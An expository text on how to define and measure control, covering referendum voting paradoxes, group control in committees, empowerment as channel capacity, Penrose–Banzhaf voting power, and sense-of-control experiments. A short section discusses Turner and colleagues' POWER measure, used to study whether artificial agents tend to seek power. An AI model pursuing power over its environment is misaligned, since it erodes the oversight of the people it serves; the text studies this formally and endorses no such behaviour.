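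The outcome could not be everyone's last choice if their preferences were separable. If a roommate has separable preferences and his first choice is the grill and table without internet, he must rank internet alone last, because it gives him the result he doesn't want on every proposal. But even with separable preferences, all three could prefer buying nothing to buying everything. Suppose each item they buy gives a roommate 1 unit of utility if he voted for it and −3 if he voted against it. Buying everything gives each of them 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, and buying nothing gives them 0.

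Özkal-Sanver and Sanver (2003), in *Ensuring Pareto Optimality by Referendum Voting*, consider voting rules that treat all voters alike and apply the same method to each proposal. They prove that, even if all preferences are separable, such a rule can prevent results of this kind only if there are exactly two proposals, the number of voters is odd, and the method is majority rule.

Majority rule works in that case because more than half the voters are on the winning side of each proposal, so at least one voter is on the winning side of both. That voter gets her first choice, so no other outcome can be better for everyone. With three proposals, the majorities may have no voter in common, as the roommates' votes show.

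One remedy is to vote on the proposals one at a time and announce each result before the next vote. If the roommates have already agreed to buy the grill and the table, they all prefer to buy nothing more, so they unanimously reject the internet. Lacy and Niou find that both sequential voting and vote-trading prevent a referendum from selecting an outcome that everyone ranks last.

Xia and colleagues show that sequential voting can still produce bad results. In one of their examples with three proposals, the result is worse for every voter than four of the other seven outcomes. Voters know all the other results only when they cast the last vote, so in earlier votes they still have to guess how the later ones will turn out.

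They show that sequential voting works better if we can order the proposals so that each voter's preference on a proposal depends only on the results of earlier ones. This condition is much weaker than separability, but Ann's preferences at the original dinner would not satisfy it in either order, because her favourite wine depends on the food and her favourite food depends on the wine.

### A unanimous vote

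Suppose a committee of five decides by majority vote whether a bill passes, and all five members want it to pass and vote for it. If any one member had preferred it to fail and voted against it, it would still have passed four to one. So no member controls the result. But if all five had preferred it to fail, it would have failed.

We can extend the preference condition to groups by changing all the members' preferences together. A group controls a variable over a range of values if the variable would take whichever value in the range all the members preferred. By this test, the committee controls whether the bill passes, although none of its members does. But if the bill had needed every vote to pass, each member would have controlled the result given the others' support, because any member could have stopped it.

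The roommates also control which items they buy, since they would get any combination that they all ranked first and voted for. This is consistent with their buying everything when none of them wanted to, because the test covers only cases where they agree on a first choice. They all ranked buying everything last, but each had a different first choice.

In the logic of Herzig and colleagues, a group brings about a basic fact only if at least one of its members does, because only an individual who controls a variable can change it. A unanimous vote doesn't fit this rule if we treat the bill's passing as a basic fact. We can instead give each member a variable for their own vote and define the bill's passing as "at least three votes are yes". Each member then controls one vote, and any three members together can decide the result.

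The test for groups needs a further restriction, because the committee plus a passer-by also passes it. If all six people preferred the bill to fail, it would fail, even though the passer-by's preference makes no difference. We can restrict the test to groups that control the result but would lose control if any member left. After the unanimous vote, there are ten such groups, each with three members. Every committee member belongs to six of them, and the passer-by belongs to none.

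The same restriction helps with the small business owner who would stay whatever the tax rate. The owners who would move away may control the rate together, but adding him to their group makes no difference. He therefore benefits from their control of the rate without sharing in it.

The size of a majority also affects who has control. If the committee had passed the bill by three votes to two, each of the three supporters could have changed the result alone. With four supporters, two would have had to switch, and with five, three would. Voting-power indices count how often a member's vote would be decisive across many possible ways the committee could split, so a member can have some power on these indices even when a particular vote is unanimous.

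## Degrees of control

Under the preference condition, an agent either controls a variable or doesn't, but control can come in degrees. Ann seems to have a good deal of control over the wine when her request works nine times in ten, and a member of a committee of three has more control over the result than one voter among thousands.

An agent may be able to select more or fewer values, get the selected value more or less reliably, and do so under more or fewer background conditions. (Kearns's effectiveness, fineness and extent cover similar ground.) Take three tenants:

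- The first has a dial with eleven settings, from 15 to 25 degrees, but the heater follows it on only nine days in ten, at random.
- The second has a switch with two settings that always works.
- The third has the same dial as the first, and it works perfectly except in a frost, which comes on one day in ten.

The second tenant has the most reliable control but the fewest temperatures to choose from. The first and third get the temperature they want about equally often, but the third can tell beforehand which days are bad. To say who has the most control, we have to weigh these differences against each other, and the standard measures do this in different ways.

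### Channel capacity

In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure of control called *empowerment*, based on communication theory. The agent's action is like a message sent through a channel, and the variable's later value is like the message received. Empowerment is the channel's capacity, which is the most information that the agent's actions could transmit to the variable.

The *entropy* of a variable measures how uncertain its value is:

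H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

It is 0 if the value is certain and 1 bit for a fair coin. H(X | A) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once we know the action A. The agent's empowerment over X is then

max over p(a) of [H(X) − H(X | A)],

where p(a) is the probability with which the agent takes each action. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, stress that this is potential influence, since the maximum covers every way of mixing the actions, whether or not the agent would ever act like that. They also take the probabilities of X from interventions on the action, so a common cause of action and variable adds nothing.

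If every action has one certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of values the agent can reach. A switch with two settings gives 1 bit, and a perfect dial with eleven gives 3.46. Extra actions don't increase empowerment if they lead to the same results. In one of the first examples, an agent on a grid can move in four directions or stay still. It has 3,125 sequences of five moves, but in open space they lead to only 61 squares, so its empowerment is 5.9 bits.

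Now take a dial with two settings, warm and cool. The heater does what the dial shows with probability 0.9 and the opposite with probability 0.1. The best mix uses each setting half the time, so the room is equally likely to be warm or cool and H(X) = 1. Once we know the setting, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47,

so the capacity is about 0.53 bits. Ann's notes to the original host have the same capacity over the wine, because a request for either colour brings it with probability 0.9.

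Suppose an electrician crosses the wires, so that nine times in ten the heater does the opposite of what the dial shows. The capacity is still 0.53 bits, because the setting predicts the temperature as well as before. A tenant who knows about the wiring can turn the dial the other way and get the temperature she prefers 90% of the time, while one who doesn't know gets it only 10% of the time. Channel capacity therefore measures how much the temperature depends on a tenant's action, whereas the two tenants differ in how much it depends on their preferences.

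*Active Inference* (2026) separates *objective* empowerment, which uses the true effects of the actions, from *subjective* empowerment, which uses the effects the agent believes they have. Comparing the two does not reveal the second tenant's problem. She believes that the dial works 90% of the time, so her subjective empowerment is 0.53 bits, the same as her objective empowerment, although she is wrong about both settings.

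Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove a general result of this kind in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. If we rewire an interface so that pursuing each goal brings about what pursuing another goal used to bring about, an observer can still learn exactly as much about a person's goal by watching what happens. But if the person keeps using the interface in the old way, she may now never reach her goal.

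In one example, an interface achieves the intended goal with probability 0.9 and otherwise visibly fails, producing the same result whatever the goal was. The interface carries 0.9 bits, compared with 0.53 for the two-way dial, although both achieve the intended goal 90% of the time. A visible failure loses less information than a wrong result because nobody mistakes it for a success.

A total in bits can also hide the difference between unreliable control over many values and reliable control over fewer. Suppose a lamp has a dial with settings for red, yellow, green and blue, in that order, but half the time the lamp shows the next colour in the cycle instead of the one selected. The capacity is log₂ 4 − 1 = 1 bit, the same as for an ordinary light switch. The switch reliably turns the light on or off, but no setting of the dial guarantees a particular colour. The person using the dial can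 still choose whether the colour will be in the pair red and yellow or the pair green and blue, so her one bit corresponds to full control of that coarser variable.

### Knowing the conditions

Channel capacity also depends on what the agent knows about the background conditions. Salge and colleagues distinguish an agent who knows nothing about the state, and so has to use the average effect of each action, from one who knows the state and can use the effects that each action has in it. More knowledge never lowers the average capacity. For the original host, who heeds notes with probability 0.8, the figures are:

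| What Ann knows before writing | Average capacity |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the host | 0.53 bits |
| His taste in wine | 0.62 bits |
| Whether he heeds notes | 0.80 bits |
| Both | 0.80 bits |

The capacity is 1 bit if she knows that he heeds notes and zero if she knows that he doesn't, so the average is 0.8 bits. Learning his taste as well does not raise this average.

The gap is as large as possible with the contrary host, who switches bottles whenever he gets a note. The capacity is zero if Ann can't see which bottle he has set out, and one bit if she can.

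These capacities are graded versions of the two action conditions. For a variable with n values, the capacity without knowledge of the state reaches its maximum, log₂ n, only if each value has an action that guarantees it, which is the uniform condition. The average capacity with knowledge of the state reaches that maximum only if the state-by-state condition holds.

### Capacity over what?

Empowerment, as originally defined, measures how much an agent's actions can influence its own later sensations, so it excludes effects the agent can't perceive. This is too narrow for control over a variable, because an agent can control a variable without ever observing the result.

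We can instead choose the variable. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a "sensor" to select the parts of the future state that the agent seeks to control, so capacity depends only on those parts.

An agent's capacity can depend heavily on which variable it is measured over. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a robot assisting a person who has one of four possible goals. Over three steps, the robot can either let her flip any of seven switches unrelated to her goals, or let her reach any goal she has. With the switches, she has eight options at each step (flip one of the seven, or none), so her capacity over the whole state is 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits. With the goals, she has thirteen possible histories (reach any of the four at any of the three steps, or reach none), so her capacity is log₂ 13 ≈ 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised her empowerment over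 the whole state would therefore give her the switches, even though they give her no capacity over which goal she reaches.

### Getting the preferred value

To measure how much X depends on the agent's preference, let r(x) be the probability that X would be x if she preferred x. If her preference makes no difference, each r(x) is the ordinary probability that X is x, and the r(x) add up to 1. If she would get whichever value she preferred, each r(x) is 1.

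For a variable with two values, such as the colour of the wine, this suggests a simple measure:

D = r(white) + r(red) − 1.

D is the probability that the host's wine would follow Ann's preference, minus the probability that it would do the opposite. For the original host, D is 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, which is also the probability that he heeds notes. For a host who pours red nine times in ten whatever she writes, D is 0.1 + 0.9 − 1 = 0. For the tenant who doesn't know about the crossed wires, D is −0.8.

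Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham use similar probabilities to measure a person's power. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' description, the measure raises the probability of attaining each goal to some exponent, adds the results and takes the logarithm. The exponent determines how much reliability counts. The light switch gives two values for certain, and the lamp gives four values with probability ½ each, so with an exponent of 1 both score 2 before taking the logarithm. With an exponent of 2, the switch still scores 2 but the lamp scores only 4 × ¼ = 1. Heitzig and Potham require an exponent above 1 because they take it as an axiom that reliable attainment is better than uncertain attainment. That axiom seems right for control, but it doesn't determine which exponent above 1 to use.

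### Voting power

In 1946, Lionel Penrose, a geneticist and psychiatrist, proposed a measure of control over a vote. Felsenthal and Machover recount in *Voting Power Measurement* (2004) that other scholars largely forgot his work. John Banzhaf, a lawyer, reinvented the central idea in 1965, and the measure is now usually known by his name.

Penrose assumed that the other voters vote yes or no independently and with equal probability. In a majority vote of three, a voter is *decisive* when the other two disagree, which happens half the time, and she then always wins. The rest of the time the other two agree with each other, and half of those times they also agree with her. So she is on the winning side with probability ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾.

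Penrose defined her power as the amount by which this probability exceeds one half, and he noted that it is half the probability that she is decisive. Here both come to ¼. In 1952 he doubled the definition, which makes her power equal to the probability of being decisive:

2 × ¾ − 1 = ½.

This is D for the result of the vote, if she votes as she prefers. Penrose therefore measures breadth of conditions. A state here is one pattern of votes by the others. In each state she controls the result either completely or not at all, and her power is the share of states in which she controls it.

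Her success rate of three quarters is much less informative about her control. In a third of her successes, her side would have won without her vote, and a person whose vote nobody counted would still get the outcome she wanted half the time.

*Success versus decisiveness* (2004) proves that the equation 2 × success = 1 + decisiveness holds for every voting rule only if all patterns of votes are equally probable. Because the equation makes one figure easy to calculate from the other, some writers have treated success and decisiveness as the same thing on different scales. But the equation fails for three colleagues who always agree, since they are successful every time and never decisive. The two measures can still rank voters in the same order. Freixas and Pons prove in *Similarities and differences between Success and Decisiveness* that they do so for *anonymous* probabilities, which treat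 all voters alike.

The formula fails for the three colleagues because we learned how one would vote and inferred how the others would. If we instead *set* her vote by tossing a coin, the others vote as they would have anyway. She then wins half the time, so the formula gives 2 × ½ − 1 = 0, her true decisiveness. When her vote is set this way, the formula holds for any pattern among the other voters, as long as an extra vote for a side never makes it lose. The same distinction between learning and setting affected Ann's preferences over the wine.

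A rule can also make success one-sided. If a bill needs all three votes, a member succeeds every time when she wants it to fail, but only a quarter of the time when she wants it to pass. Her control over the result is 1 + ¼ − 1 = ¼, because her vote is decisive only when both colleagues vote yes.

Another index, by Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik, gives each member of this committee a third of the power under both unanimity and majority rule. Felsenthal and Machover explain that it was designed to measure a voter's expected share of a fixed prize, so the shares always add up to one. The total amount of control, however, depends on the voting rule. The three members' decisiveness adds up to 1½ under majority rule and ¾ under unanimity, so changing the rule can reduce every member's control over the result.

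The table compares the two-valued examples.

| | Capacity | Chance of getting the preferred value | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dial that works 90% of the time | 0.53 bits | 90% | 0.8 |
| Crossed wires, tenant knows | 0.53 bits | 90% | 0.8 |
| Crossed wires, tenant doesn't know | 0.53 bits | 10% | −0.8 |
| Host who pours red 90% of the time regardless | 0 bits | 90% for red, 10% for white | 0 |
| One of three voters, majority rule | 0.19 bits | 75% | 0.5 |

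### Averaging over goals

Another approach is to ask how well an agent could do at a range of goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use it to study whether artificial agents would tend to seek power. In their models an agent moves from state to state and receives a reward in each, and a goal is a *reward function*, which says how much each state is worth. The agent's *optimal value* is the most reward it could expect in total, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ for each step. Their measure, POWER, is

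POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)],

where R is a reward function and V*(s) is the optimal value from state s under it. They subtract R(s) because the agent has no control over starting in s, and the fraction in front keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward.

Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others. An agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of ½, the average reward. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the one it chooses has a POWER of ⅔, the average of the larger of two such rewards. With three states it is ¾, and each additional state adds less than the one before.

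On this scale, the two-way dial that works 90% of the time comes to 0.9 × ⅔ + 0.1 × ⅓ ≈ 0.63, if the room stays as the heater first makes it. Crossing the wires doesn't change the result, because the optimal policy is then to turn the dial the other way. POWER, like channel capacity, therefore measures what an agent could get from its actions if it knew their effects. Turner and colleagues also consider dropping the assumption that the agent acts optimally. The unaware tenant would then get about 0.37 on average, so she would do better with no dial.

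The result depends on which goals we average over and how we weight them. If all the weight is on one goal, a cool room, then a heater stuck on cool has the highest possible POWER, 1, while the dial has only 0.9. Turner and colleagues themselves note that even a state the agent can never leave has maximal POWER if only that state is worth anything. The Alignment Forum post *categorical measure theoretic approach to optimal policies* treats this sensitivity as the main problem with the approach.

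They compare two states under many distributions of goals. Roughly, if the options in one state include a copy of the options in the other, with different states in the corresponding places, the first state has at least as much POWER for most distributions. This can justify saying that one state gives an agent more power than another, but not how much more.

Averaging over a single goal also measures only success, and it has the same problem with luck. The value of control measures what Ann would gain from choosing the wine, so it rightly uses her actual utilities. But to measure how much control she already has, we need to average over preferences she might have, and these should cover every value in the range.

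Even then, the average can be high when the preference condition fails. A tenant who can get every whole temperature from 15 to 24 but never 25 can get the temperature she prefers for ten values out of eleven. Saying that she fully controls the temperature from 15 to 24 is more informative. If the range is already fixed, we could use the lowest r(x) instead of the average, so that one unreachable value brings the score to zero.

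*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) offers a way to avoid choosing weights. On one of its definitions, one agent has more power than another if she can bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that the other can, and at least one more. A perfect dial gives more power than one that works 90% of the time, because it lets the tenant set the chance of a warm room anywhere from 0 to 1, rather than only from 0.1 to 0.9. But this definition leaves many pairs of agents unranked. The stuck heater makes a cool room certain, which the imperfect dial can't do, but the dial allows other probabilities that the stuck heater doesn't, so neither gives more power than the other. That result is reasonable for power to get a cool room, but not for control over the temperature, because the tenant with the stuck heater has none.

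### The sense of control

Psychologists have tested which of these measures best predicts people's own judgements. Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz (2025), in *Testing an Integrative Framework for the Sense of Control*, define the sense of control as readiness to collect rewards not yet announced. They propose a measure based on the highest probability of reaching each possible next state with any available action. The measure gives more weight to states the person can reach for certain when its parameter ℓ is above 1, and to having many states the person might reach when ℓ is below 1. When ℓ is 1, it is equivalent to counting distinct actions.

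They tested it with a game in which a gold coin appears at random in one of the outer squares of a three-by-three room. The twelve rooms offered different numbers of actions, and some actions could end in more than one square. On each of 132 trials, 71 participants saw two rooms and chose the one they would rather be in to collect gold, knowing that the experimenter would then pick the best action available in that room.

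The new measure best explained the choices of 50 of the 71, and it predicted more than 80% of their decisions. A plain count of the available actions did best for 17, and a model that gave each room its own score did best for the other four. About two thirds of the 50 favoured possible reachability, and one third favoured certainty. Given a choice between something like the four-colour lamp and something like the light switch, most of the 50 would therefore probably take the lamp, contrary to Heitzig and Potham's axiom.

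Participants also answered questionnaires, including one on *locus of control*, the extent to which people think what happens to them depends on themselves. One component of the answers correlated at 0.45 with the fitted value of ℓ, and people who reported a more internal locus of control tended to favour possibility over certainty. Modirshanechi and colleagues say they need more data to examine this link.

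The experiment is good evidence that people care about more than the number of buttons they have, and that they differ in how they weigh reliability against variety. It is weaker evidence about what they call control, because they were asked where they would rather collect gold. Someone could prefer the room with more possible squares and still say that she would have more control in the other room.

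The experiment also couldn't separate dependence on action from dependence on preference, because the experimenter always chose the best action and no participant could miss a coin by misunderstanding the controls. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to let participants act for themselves, secretly swap the controls for some of them, and ask how much control they had. Until they noticed the swap, participants in the position of the tenant with crossed wires would presumably say they had plenty. They would be reporting their sense of control accurately but would be wrong about how much control they had.
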